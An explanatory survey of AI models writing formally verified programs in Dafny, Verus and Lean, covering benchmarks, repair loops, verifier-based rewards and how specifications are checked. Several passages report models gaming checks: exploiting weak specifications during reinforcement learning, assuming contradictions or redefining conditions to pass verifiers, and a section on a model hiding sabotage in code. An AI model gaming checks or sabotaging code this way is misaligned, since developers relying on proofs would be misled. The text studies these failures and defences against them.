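Lean is a *proof assistant*, in which the author writes the steps of a proof and the software checks them. For the sum, the author would typically use induction, proving the formula for 0 and then proving that if it holds for k, it holds for k + 1. Short automatic procedures called *tactics* fill in routine steps, and a small core called the *kernel* checks the final proof. Lean proofs take more writing than Dafny annotations but can establish facts that a solver fails to prove.

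Lean proofs are also easier for outsiders to check. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas a Verus pass is a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus. They work for Asymptotic, which builds a Lean-backed verifier, but the distinction is real. A flaw in Lean's kernel could still let a false proof through.

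Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, combine the two approaches in Velvet, a verifier that runs inside Lean and supports testing, automatic solving and written proofs. One example program decides whether a number is not prime by trying divisors up to its square root. Velvet derives 15 proof obligations from the program and proves 14 automatically. The last is the number theory fact that a number above 1 is prime if nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it, and a person or an AI prover has to prove it in Lean.

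LeetProof, the agent system that Feng and colleagues built on Velvet, tests the code and the proposed invariants on random inputs before trying to prove anything, so it wastes less effort on false statements. On 50 programming problems, it fully proved significantly more solutions than a Lean-only approach with the same budget. Dafny users have to trust that the tool's proof obligations imply that the program is correct, but for Velvet, Lean has checked a proof of this.

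### Success rates in the three languages

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, taking some from older benchmarks and having language models write or translate others. Each task is a file with gaps where the code and proof belong. A script inserts the model's answer, rejects it if it uses a known trick such as telling the verifier to assume the result, and runs the verifier. If the answer fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with five attempts for most tasks.

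The main success rates reported in September 2025 were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A task counted as solved if any of nine models solved it, so these rates overstate how often a developer using one model would have succeeded. They also aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because each language had a different mix of tasks.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, removed that second problem. They had experts write specifications for 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting methods and searches through networks, and each specification had the same meaning in all three languages. A language model then checked whether each verified program used the required algorithm.

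| Benchmark | Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Any of nine | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Best single model | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 31% (GPT-5) | 18% (GPT-5) |
| AlgoVeri | Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| AlgoVeri | GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 43% | 12% | 12% |

Dafny stayed well ahead when the tasks were the same, so easier tasks don't fully explain its lead. Zhao and colleagues looked at where the models got stuck. In Dafny, they usually wrote valid code and could use their remaining attempts to work on the logic. In Verus, they often wrote code that the tool couldn't parse. In Lean, they struggled to find the right proof steps and sometimes cited lemmas that don't exist. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics, where people use it differently than they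 do for code.

Dafny accepted 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers, but only 40% also passed the check on the algorithm. Some of the answers that failed only this check got past Dafny by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others were valid proofs about a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

### Feedback from the verifier

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, measured each step of the work separately, using 1,006 problems from programming contests in Rust with Verus. GPT-5.5 did best overall. With one attempt at each task, it had these success rates:

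| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code from an English description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Write the proof, given the specification and code | 13.8% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

The last figure is close to the 7.7% expected if the three steps succeeded independently at these rates. Writing proofs was the main obstacle, but writing one in a single attempt without feedback is unusually hard, since even experts rely on the verifier's messages. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% with ten independent attempts per problem and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair using error messages.

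AxDafny, a system by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, builds an agent around such a loop. In each round:

1. A language model proposes a complete Dafny file.
2. Fixed checks confirm that the original specification is still there and that the file contains no construct that bypasses the proof.
3. Dafny verifies the file and reports any obligations it could not prove.
4. A second model looks for cheating that the fixed checks miss, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.
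5. If the file fails, the first model sees its last attempt and the feedback, along with a running summary of lessons from earlier rounds.

GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of 250 contest problems in Dafny in a single attempt, while AxDafny solved 56.4% with up to 20 rounds. AxDafny's success rate was 75% on easy problems and 28% on hard ones.

Breen and colleagues then translated the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the contests' original tests. Only 38 of 127 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from the translation, but the specifications also didn't limit running time, so the agent could choose slow methods that were easy to prove correct. If a slow program ran on a public server, an attacker could exploit it to take the service offline, even though the program met its specification.

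Smaller models also gain from feedback. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that open models almost never produced verified Dafny from a description alone. Gemma 4 31B succeeded on 10 of 11 problems when given the method's signature and the verifier's messages, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of its success rate.

Stronger models have since overcome the obstacle VeriContest identified. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues translated the benchmark's code and specifications into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. The model proved all 1,325 theorems, covering 1,007 problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each, and Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check. The model could run Lean freely between official checks, so this test differs from one that allows a single attempt without feedback.

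Opus 5.5 also attempted Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first try and 49 within ten rounds. The reference Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them. Memorisation is less likely to explain the Lean results, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before. In a smaller test of ten theorems, GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten for about 40 cents each, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

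A hard theorem may need more work than one agent can keep track of. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a system that splits a Lean proof into smaller goals, works on each separately, and splits the difficult ones again. A monitor stops attempts that aren't making progress. With the same underlying model, the system raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%.

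*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea on a larger scale. In its system, EasyProver, an agent can start other agents, each with its own workspace, and receives only their findings. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents. With Claude Fable 5, EasyProver proved or disproved the statement in each of the 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. This was easier than the task on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 8%, because EasyProver works from a fixed statement about a finished program and doesn't write the program. Still, the result shows that Lean proofs of textbook algorithms are now feasible.

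There hasn't been comparable progress on the end-to-end task. In November 2026, *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al.) reported an end-to-end success rate of 7.8% on VeriContest's LeetCode problems, but it used Claude Opus 4.7, which is much older than Opus 5.5. A newer model would probably do far better, and writing specifications would probably become the bottleneck. If the newer model wrote specifications no better than GPT-5.5, its end-to-end rate could not exceed 57%.

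End-to-end success rates are higher on simpler tasks. In *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), a system used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write C programs with specifications and proofs for 164 small tasks. The verifier accepted 124 of the programs, but only 77 counted as full successes because an accepted proof can establish much less than the user asked for.

### Making verified programs to train on

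Models see little verified code in training. Breen and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 120,000 Dafny files, compared with 400 million Python files. ATLAS, a system by Bakšys and colleagues, generates more verified code from contest problems that already have a Python solution and tests. A language model first writes a Dafny specification for the problem. ATLAS then freezes the specification, and a model writes the code and proof. The result counts only if it keeps the specification and passes both the verifier and the tests.

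Models often write specifications that are too weak, and Bakšys and colleagues found that repeated error correction made them weaker still. ATLAS therefore checks each specification against known answers before freezing it. For the sum program with n = 3, the specification should accept the correct total, 6, and reject a wrong one, such as 7. A postcondition that required only a total of at least zero would accept both, so ATLAS would flag it as too weak.

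ATLAS succeeded on 47% of the easy problems and 20% of the hardest, producing 2,751 verified programs. Each run also yielded several kinds of training exercise, such as writing a specification from a description, writing code from a specification, or repairing a broken proof. Failed attempts supplied realistic mistakes to repair. The total was about 19,000 training examples, seven times the number of programs.

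Bakšys and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model from 2024, on these examples. Its success rate rose from 32.4% to 56.9% on DafnyBench, where the model adds missing proof hints to existing programs, and from 15.8% to 65.8% on DafnySynthesis, where it writes verified programs from scratch.

### The verifier as a reward

Verifiers can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Tan trained open models with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same task, and rewarded programs that Dafny accepted. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications by writing programs that satisfied them without solving the problem. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers over several turns, the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

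A second difficulty is that a pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every attempt at a task fails. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give partial credit based on the verifier's error messages. They sort the proof obligations into types, such as postconditions, loop invariants and safety conditions like staying within an array. The partial score is

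Ω = Σ w r / Σ w

where r is the share of obligations of one type that the program meets and w is that type's weight. Both sums run over the types that occur in the task. When the model has to write code, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety conditions 0.5. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety conditions, and a program fails one of each. Its score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.5, or about 0.58.

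Ma and colleagues fix the list of obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding trivial ones. A fully verified program earns a bonus of 2, for a score of up to 3. A program that changes the specification loses the bonus and a further point, so it scores below any honest attempt. A program that makes the verifier assume something that should be proved loses 3 points, so it scores lower than no answer.

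The researchers tested the method on a version of DafnyBench in which the model writes both code and proof. An open Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters solved 66.1% of unseen tasks before training, 71.0% after training with a pass-or-fail reward, and 93.5% after training with a reward that gave partial credit. Fine-tuning it on the reference solutions instead lowered the rate to 53.2%. Part of the gain from partial credit came from a second model, trained only to write proof hints, that helped finish incomplete proofs. Without this second model, the rate was 88.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.6% without this training. The trained model also improved on Verus tasks, from 17.2% to 36.6%, although it had trained only on Dafny.

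A verifier provides a more reliable reward than a vulnerability detector. When a sound verifier accepts a program, no input can violate the specification, so training can't reinforce missed violations. The verifier rejects some correct programs because their proofs lack a hint, but this only slows learning and pushes the model towards code that is easier to prove. The model also can't earn the reward by deleting code, as long as the specification defines what the code must return. The remaining weak point is the specification, as Tan's first experiment showed.

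Getting a verdict also takes little effort or compute, because nobody has to write attacks for each task and no large model has to judge the answers. Ganguly and colleagues report that a typical Lean check takes about 0.2 seconds once the libraries are loaded. These savings depend on already having a formal specification for every task, whereas a static analyser can run on any code it supports.

### Proofs of security properties

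Most of this research measures whether small algorithms compute the right answer. AlgoVeri uses textbook algorithms, AxDafny and VeriContest use contest problems, and the median VeriContest solution has 33 lines of code. Their specifications don't describe an attacker, so a high score is little evidence that a model could prove the file server never accesses files outside its folder. A high score also doesn't show that a model can handle larger programs. In *Vero* (2026), the best agent fully completed only 27 of 43 multi-file Lean projects.

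Proving code correct also provides some security as a by-product. Dafny and Verus reject any program that might read outside an array, whatever its postcondition. Ganguly and colleagues go further with AEGIS, a set of 11,533 statements about Rust programs translated into Lean. The translation turns an overflow, a division by zero or an out-of-range index into an explicit failure, so a proof that the program always returns a result must rule out all three, which can cause crashes even in safe Rust.

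Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 AEGIS statements. The rate was 84% for statements about edge cases and 31% for explicit contracts. A model wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

Memory safety is the security property best suited to automation because it means much the same thing in every program, so nobody has to write a new specification. *AutoSOUP* (2026) automates *unit proofs*, which check one component of a program in isolation. It sets how much surrounding code to include, how many iterations of each loop to examine and how to represent the code left out. These choices keep the computation manageable, but the result holds only under them. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries are a broadly similar but much larger effort.

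Access rules and cryptography need specifications of their own. For access rules, Bakšys and colleagues cite the engine that decides who may do what in Amazon's cloud. Specialists at AWS rewrote it and verified it in Dafny, and it now runs a billion times per second. For cryptography, Tan built a benchmark from an effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses. Tan's system for splitting up proofs had done well on small tasks, but its preliminary results on this benchmark were weak.

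Information flow is harder to state because it involves comparing different runs of a program. The usual property is *noninterference*, which for secrets means that changing a secret never changes what an outsider can observe. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small language for programming AI agents and a Lean proof of noninterference that covers every agent written in it. The guarantee is about probabilities, because language models answer partly at random, and it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

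*PerMIT* (2026) proves a related property in Lean for an agent's long-term memory. Provided the system meets the stated deployment conditions, the protected model receives the same input in any two runs that differ only in untrusted stored text, whatever an attacker wrote there. Both projects show that such guarantees can be stated precisely and proved. The benchmarks for model-written proofs contain few if any tasks of this type, so their scores are weak evidence of how much of the work a model could do without an expert.

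## Writing a specification and checking that it says what was meant

Claude Opus 5.5 could prove all of VeriContest's theorems because Xie and colleagues had already supplied the specifications and had at least two experts review each one. A developer who wants a new program has only a request in ordinary language, which someone has to turn into a formula before there is anything to prove.

A verifier can't catch a mistake in translating a request into a specification, because it checks the program only against the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list. The specification might require the output to be in increasing order but not require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then provably meet the specification.

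As code and proofs become easier to produce, writing and checking the specification accounts for more of the remaining work and risk. The AI safety organisation Apart Research made this argument when it announced a fellowship on secure program synthesis in 2026, adding that an error in a specification carries over into every program built from it. A better prover doesn't help with such errors. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct specifications much less often than correct code. The gap was far wider for Qwen 3.6, a small open model, which wrote correct code for 82.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 0.4%.

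Sometimes a request is ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that occurs more than once. A model could write a verified program for either reading, and only the user knows which one is right.

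### Where specifications come from

Traditionally, an expert writes the specification. Xie and colleagues wrote VeriContest's first 91 by hand, aiming to make each one *sound*, meaning that every correct program satisfies it, and *complete*, meaning that every program that satisfies it is correct. The sorting specification above is sound but incomplete. Writing specifications by hand is slow, and few people can do it. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a research agenda for using formal methods to check the work of AI systems, calls it very difficult even for experts and says that nobody has come close to making it easy.

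A model can also draft the specification from a description, which Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, calls *intent formalisation*. The simplest output is tests, followed by assertions that a program checks as it runs, and then the logical contracts of Dafny and Verus. The most detailed output is a specification in a specialised language, from which a tool can generate the program. In one experiment that Lahiri describes, models wrote postconditions for Java methods from large projects with hundreds of known bugs, and these caught one bug in eight.

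The specialised languages have been used to build usable software. 3DGen uses several AI agents to translate internet standards from prose into 3D, a language for describing data formats. Another tool then compiles each description into a *parser*, the part of a program that reads incoming data, along with a proof that the parser is correct and memory-safe. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 network formats. This works partly because a data format is a narrow subject with a detailed written standard, and most programs have neither advantage.

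For older software, the best available description may be the code itself. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) gives a model a method and several deliberately broken versions of it, and requires postconditions that hold for the original and fail for the broken versions. This treats the original as correct, so if it were a file server with a path traversal flaw, the specification could record the flaw as intended behaviour.

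Chorus, a project from Apart Research's May 2026 hackathon, partly avoids this by studying the code that calls a function. Programmers who call a function often take precautions that reveal what they believe it needs. Chorus inferred from 30 calls to Python's `groupby`, which groups neighbouring items, that the input should already be sorted. The function's built-in description doesn't mention this.

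### Asking the user to choose between behaviours

Most users can't read a formula, but they can say whether a particular result is what they wanted. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs that make them produce different outputs. It then shows the user an input with a possible output and asks whether the output is right.

Suppose the user asks for the elements that two lists share. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some candidate programs return [2] and others return [2, 2]. If the user rejects [2, 2], TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates. The user's answer also becomes a permanent test. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written programs without TiCoder and 84% with it.

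This method depends on the candidates behaving differently. If every candidate for the file server joins the visitor's file name to the folder without a check, they will all handle a name containing ".." segments in the same way, and TiCoder will not ask about it. Models often repeat the same security mistakes, so the method probably works better for clarifying ambiguous requests than for catching overlooked attacks. A tool could ask about hostile inputs even when the candidates agree, but it would need a list of attacks to ask about.

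### How much a specification should fix

The least demanding option is to specify a few security properties, such as the rule that the file server opens only files inside its folder. Such a rule fits on one line, and a reader can judge whether it is right. But it still allows the server to return the wrong file from that folder.

A full functional description says what the program must return for every input. It can still leave some choices open. If φ(x, y) means that y is an acceptable output for the input x, the description fixes the output completely only when

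for all x, y, y′: if φ(x, y) and φ(x, y′), then y = y′

A specification for finding the shared elements of two lists fails this condition if it doesn't fix their order, because it then allows more than one output, such as 2, 3 and 3, 2. The condition also applies only to the returned value, not to running time. Many of the programs that Breen and colleagues' system verified met their specifications but were too slow to pass the original tests.

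*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) proposes giving a coding model "zero degrees of freedom" by attaching an *executable oracle*, a tool that automatically judges the result, to every aspect of the program that matters. Regehr assumes that a model can't be trusted to do well on anything it is free to do badly. For example, Claude's C Compiler, which Claude wrote, passed a large standard test suite but still had 34 bugs that made it translate programs wrongly. Tools that generate random test programs would have exposed them. The compiler also produced slow code, which Regehr attributes to the lack of any check on speed.

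Several oracles together can prevent cheating that each would allow alone. Regehr had OpenAI's Codex write functions that a compiler uses to predict bits of a number. One oracle checked that the predictions were never wrong, and another measured how much each function predicted. A function could pass the first check by predicting nothing or do well on the second by guessing every bit, but only a good function does well on both. Codex's results were better than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler, but nothing limited the length of the functions, and some became very long.

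Regehr describes zero degrees of freedom as an aspiration and lists security among the qualities that no current oracle can fully control. Random testing finds many flaws but can miss others, such as the misuse of a cryptography library. Software architecture and needless complexity are also hard to measure. Each added requirement is also another formula that somebody could get wrong.

### Can a proof stop sabotage by the code's author?

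A proof can protect developers even when they don't fully trust the model that writes their code. For example, a model could hide an error in the Dafny program that adds up the numbers from 0 to n, so that it returns a wrong total for one value of n. Tests are unlikely to try that value, but the postcondition is false for it, so no valid proof exists and a sound verifier will reject the program. If φ fully describes what the program should do, a proof of S ⊨ φ rules out every hidden departure from it.

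The same reasoning covers outside attacks that the specification doesn't mention. An attacker who could make the program run arbitrary code could make it return a wrong total. A valid proof therefore rules out every such takeover, including by techniques nobody has invented yet, if the verifier's model of how programs run is accurate. Even a weak specification has this effect if it forbids something that an attacker in full control could do.

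A weak specification offers far less protection from a dishonest author, who can choose a harm that it permits. The folder rule doesn't stop such an author from making the server return altered files or send each visitor's requests to a stranger. A full description of the returned contents would rule out the altered files but not the forwarded requests, because it doesn't cover network traffic. A program can also leak information through its running time, its log entries, or any choice that the specification leaves open, such as the order of a list. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* accepts that code could satisfy every stated rule and still be dangerous in a way that nobody specified, or that nobody could specify formally.

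The argument also fails if the code's author controls the specification, because the author can leave out any requirement the program will violate. This can happen without bad intent. The models in Tan's first reinforcement learning experiment learned to exploit weak specifications because training rewarded programs that the verifier accepted. Someone other than the author therefore has to write the specification, or at least check it. The compiler and the verifier also have to be sound, or the author could attack those instead.

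### "Verified but Vacuous"

Papers often report how many generated programs a verifier accepted as a single success rate. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty and colleagues argue that this figure mixes up three separate questions:

1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification match the requirement?

They illustrate the difference with a function that should return the largest number in a list. A separate specification file correctly defines a condition called `MaxCorrect`, but the function has no postcondition, so Dafny has nothing to prove about the result and accepts the function. The program passes the first check and fails the second.

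In another version, the function does refer to `MaxCorrect`, but the condition is too weak. In Dafny, the program might look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, this function returns 0. Dafny accepts it because `MaxCorrect` requires only that the answer not be negative. The program passes the first two checks but fails the third. A proper definition would require m to be in the list and no item to be larger than m.

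For the second check, Vempaty and colleagues wrote a small tool that reads the program's text and accepts the program if at least one `ensures` clause names something the specification file defines. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second.

They applied the tool to a method published by Li and colleagues in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. They reran the method with Claude Opus 4.7, generating ten answers to each task in three benchmarks.

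| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the answer | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted answers with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted answers with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is the example in the method's prompt, which lists expected results for a few inputs instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumes that these results hold, and the program checks them only when it runs. The model copied this pattern. Most of the code was good, with 92.6% of the HumanEval answers passing the benchmark's basic tests, but very little of the evidence for that came from Dafny's acceptance. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting only the acceptance rate, not the method itself.

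They also warn that a missing reference doesn't show that a proof is empty. For example, a function that doubles a number x might have the meaningful postcondition that its result equals 2x, but the tool rejects this because it names nothing in the specification file. Conversely, the tool would accept a reference to a condition that is always true. On HumanEval, unfair rejections affect the result only slightly, because 94.7% of the accepted answers had no postcondition and only 3.4% had one that the tool might have rejected unfairly. Even without a postcondition, Dafny's usual checks, such as the one on array bounds, still apply.

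Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, rejects any component that fails the second check. They used it to write Rust programs, again with Opus 4.7, and ran the verified programs on hidden tests. On a set of basic programming tasks, 124 of 1,080 verified programs (11.5%) failed. On VeriContest's LeetCode problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests.

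Hidden tests can't reveal a weak specification when the code happens to be right. Of the 1,545 verified programs for the LeetCode problems, 1,316 passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (about 35% of the total) also had a specification that passed VeriContest's own checks. The 14.8% failure rate on the hidden tests is therefore far too low an estimate of how often the specification is inadequate, which is what people who rely on a proof need to know.

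### Running specifications on right and wrong answers

Most of those specifications had to pass Post2Exe, a check that Xie and colleagues built for VeriContest. It turns a postcondition into a program that takes an input and an output and reports whether the postcondition allows that output. As in ATLAS's filter for weak specifications, a good postcondition allows the correct outputs and rejects the wrong ones.

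Xie and colleagues take correct outputs from a program that experts have already verified. To get wrong outputs, they use a language model to write up to five plausible but faulty versions of that program, and another tool to make small mechanical changes to the code. If these don't produce enough wrong outputs, they alter correct ones directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs.

Post2Exe could convert 85% of VeriContest's postconditions. Some of the rest covered infinitely many values, which no program can check one by one, so people reviewed them by hand. The wrong outputs exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in a collection experts had already reviewed. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number doesn't occur. The postcondition lacked the requirement that each position be either −1 or at least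 0, so it accepted −9 and −8.

Post2Exe relies on a correct program to supply the outputs, but this kind of check can also take place before any code exists. Lahiri describes a method that needs only a set of tests, each with an input i and its correct output o. A specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every pair (i, o). Its completeness is the share of altered outputs that it rejects:

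completeness = rejected pairs (i, o′) / all pairs (i, o′)

where o′ is an altered version of o. Dafny specifications can contain statements that a computer can't simply run, so Lahiri's method evaluates them symbolically.

GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements shared by two lists. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists and to appear only once, and experts had rated it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it correctly accepts 2, 3 and rejects 2, 5, but it also accepts an empty list because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Replacing the one-way implication `==>` with the two-way `<==>` in Dafny fixes this. Across the whole set of specifications, the automatic check found three that experts had rated wrongly.

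These scores depend on which wrong outputs the researchers try. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gets them from program variants with swapped operations, such as minus for plus, and has a language model add subtler mistakes if those aren't enough. *POSTCONDBENCH* describes a specification's rejection of all such variants as only a proxy for its completeness. For security, the variants and inputs would need to include attacks, such as a request that reaches a private file through a symbolic link.

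### Translating the specification back into English

A model can also compare the specification with the original request. However, a model that has just read a request to sort a list may interpret the specification as describing sorting and miss what it leaves out. Amster and colleagues therefore split the task between two models. The first is given only the specification and describes its guarantees in plain English. The second compares this description with the request, without access to the specification.

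In one example, the request is to remove the first element of an array, but the specification requires the result to equal the array from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model describes the result as every element except the last, and the second model flags that this removes the wrong end.

To test the method, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal statement. About a third of the pairs contain a rewrite that doesn't change the statement's meaning, such as a double negation, so a model can't score well just by spotting edits. The table gives the average of two rates, the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones caught. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made all the judgements.

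| Method | Dafny | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 88.9% | 83.2% |
| Separate description and comparison | 93.1% | 87.9% |

The two-step method caught 94.5% of the unfaithful Dafny specifications, even though Dafny had accepted all of them as part of a verified program. It also rejected 8.3% of the faithful ones. If 10 of 100 specifications were wrong, it would catch nine or ten and raise seven or eight false alarms, few enough for a person to review. The Dafny examples are short textbook programs and the Lean ones are mathematics competition problems, so the rates for real software could be quite different.

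Stronger models may not need the separation. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal statement, the two-step method helped the weakest judge by up to 27 points but made almost no difference for the strongest when both had the list of rewrites and errors.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) has two agents formalise the same eligibility rules separately, one as a specification and the other as a program. If Dafny accepts the program, the two interpretations appear to agree. But the second agent can write a program that calls the first agent's specification, which guarantees agreement without an independent reading of the rules. The study searches for such calls and removes those cases from its results. Even when the agents work independently, their agreement is limited evidence that they understood the rules correctly, because two models may misread an unclear rule in the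 same way.

### The 2026 hackathon and fellowship

Apart Research ran its Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship with Atlas Computing and held a weekend hackathon on the same subject in late May. According to the newsletter *apr may 2026 ai security via formal methods* (2026), both had three tracks: obtaining and validating specifications, developing software from specifications, and making proof tools robust against attack. The fellowship offered part-time research under 14 mentors. Its published results include *claimcheck*, which three fellows wrote with researchers from Harvard and the company Midspiral.

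In one of the small hackathon pilots that Apart Research lists, a team tested specifications for who may access sensitive biological material. They compared small hand-written test suites with a combination of four automatic checks, including a solver that searches for cases where a specification departs from the intended policy. The test suites caught 63.3% of the planted faults, and the combined checks caught 98.9%. Feeding the failures back improved 29 of 30 simulated model-written specifications. However, a solver can search for departures only if someone has already expressed the intended policy formally, and most projects don't have a formal policy.

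In another system, one agent drafts a specification, a second looks for cases the draft leaves unclear, and a third answers questions about those cases on the user's behalf. The system raised the share of hidden tests passed from 73.3% to 96.2% on a held-out set of deliberately underspecified tasks. The test sets were very small, and a real user might not answer as consistently as a model.

A third project examined whether models lie about their proofs by asking two DeepSeek V4 models, under deadline pressure, whether Verus had accepted their work. Both reported the results honestly, even though they had shown that they knew how to make a failed proof look complete.

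### Does the specification fit the world?

A reader of *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* objected, and its author agreed, that better tools for specification only move the problem. Formalising a requirement splits the question of whether a program does the right thing into whether the program follows from the specification and whether the specification describes the world correctly. A machine can check the first, but the reader argued that no check inside the formal system can ever settle the second.

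The objection holds for proofs, but the methods above also use information from outside the formal system. TiCoder uses the user's answers, Post2Exe uses examples of wrong outputs, and *claimcheck* uses the original request. Each method can reveal errors in a specification but cannot show that it is correct. Lahiri accepts that the user is the only final authority on what a specification should require, and concludes that tools should get as much information as possible from each question put to the user.

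A person may also have less to review, because a specification can be much shorter than the program. This works well for a one-line rule such as the folder property but helps less with full functional descriptions, which can be nearly as long as the code. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33.

The hardest errors to find are the ones that the request and the specification share. The file server's specification assumes that the disk doesn't change while the function runs. The owner's request to serve only public files doesn't mention other processes, so comparing the two texts would reveal no conflict. Example replies wouldn't expose the assumption either, unless someone thought to include one where a file changes during the run. Finding this error requires someone who knows how the server will run.

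## Building whole programs with proofs

Most programs in the benchmarks where models write code and proofs would fit on a page. A real product has thousands of functions that call each other, so it needs many more specifications, and all the proofs have to fit together. Several projects have gone further, with proofs about a whole textbook, parts of a blockchain and a small operating system.

### One specification for a class of tasks

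Writing a separate specification for every function takes a lot of expert time. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models instead translated a textbook under one general definition of a correct translation. The book, *Logical Foundations*, teaches formal reasoning about programs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The models had to rewrite its 1,276 formal statements in Lean and prove that each one kept its meaning:

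1. A tool called rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and generates a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. A model writes the Lean translation.
3. A converter turns the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
4. The model writes a Rocq proof that the two versions are equivalent.
5. rocq-dove checks that the proof is valid, proves the generated theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions.

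Defining "equivalent" takes some care. Two data types A and B are *isomorphic*, written A ≅ B, if there are functions that convert each into the other and back without losing anything. This is too loose for logical statements, because any two true statements are isomorphic. A model could translate "my compiler is correct" as "1 = 1". rocq-dove therefore also compares how the two versions are built. If F builds a type out of two others, its translation F′ has to satisfy

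(C ≅ C′) → (D ≅ D′) → (F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′))

for all C, C′, D and D′. Equivalent parts must give equivalent wholes, which "1 = 1" can't do for a statement about a compiler.

The models translated 1,237 statements (97%) without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and blocked the remaining 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, about 350 times as long as those 15 hours. The 15 hours don't include building rocq-dove, so the ratio is a better guide to the labor saved on the next translation than on this one. The newest model on Theorem's comparison chart is Claude Opus 4.5, so current models might need less help.

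Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, some on as many as 61. When a model tried to translate a statement together with all its dependencies, each extra dependency cut the number of successes to about a third, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. Theorem avoided this problem by giving the model dependencies that were already translated and verified, so it had to translate only one new statement at a time.

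The approach works for tasks where an existing program defines what the new one must do, such as translating, speeding up or tidying code. Because the proof shows that the new program behaves just like the old one, any flaws in the original would carry over.

### Agents that write their own specifications

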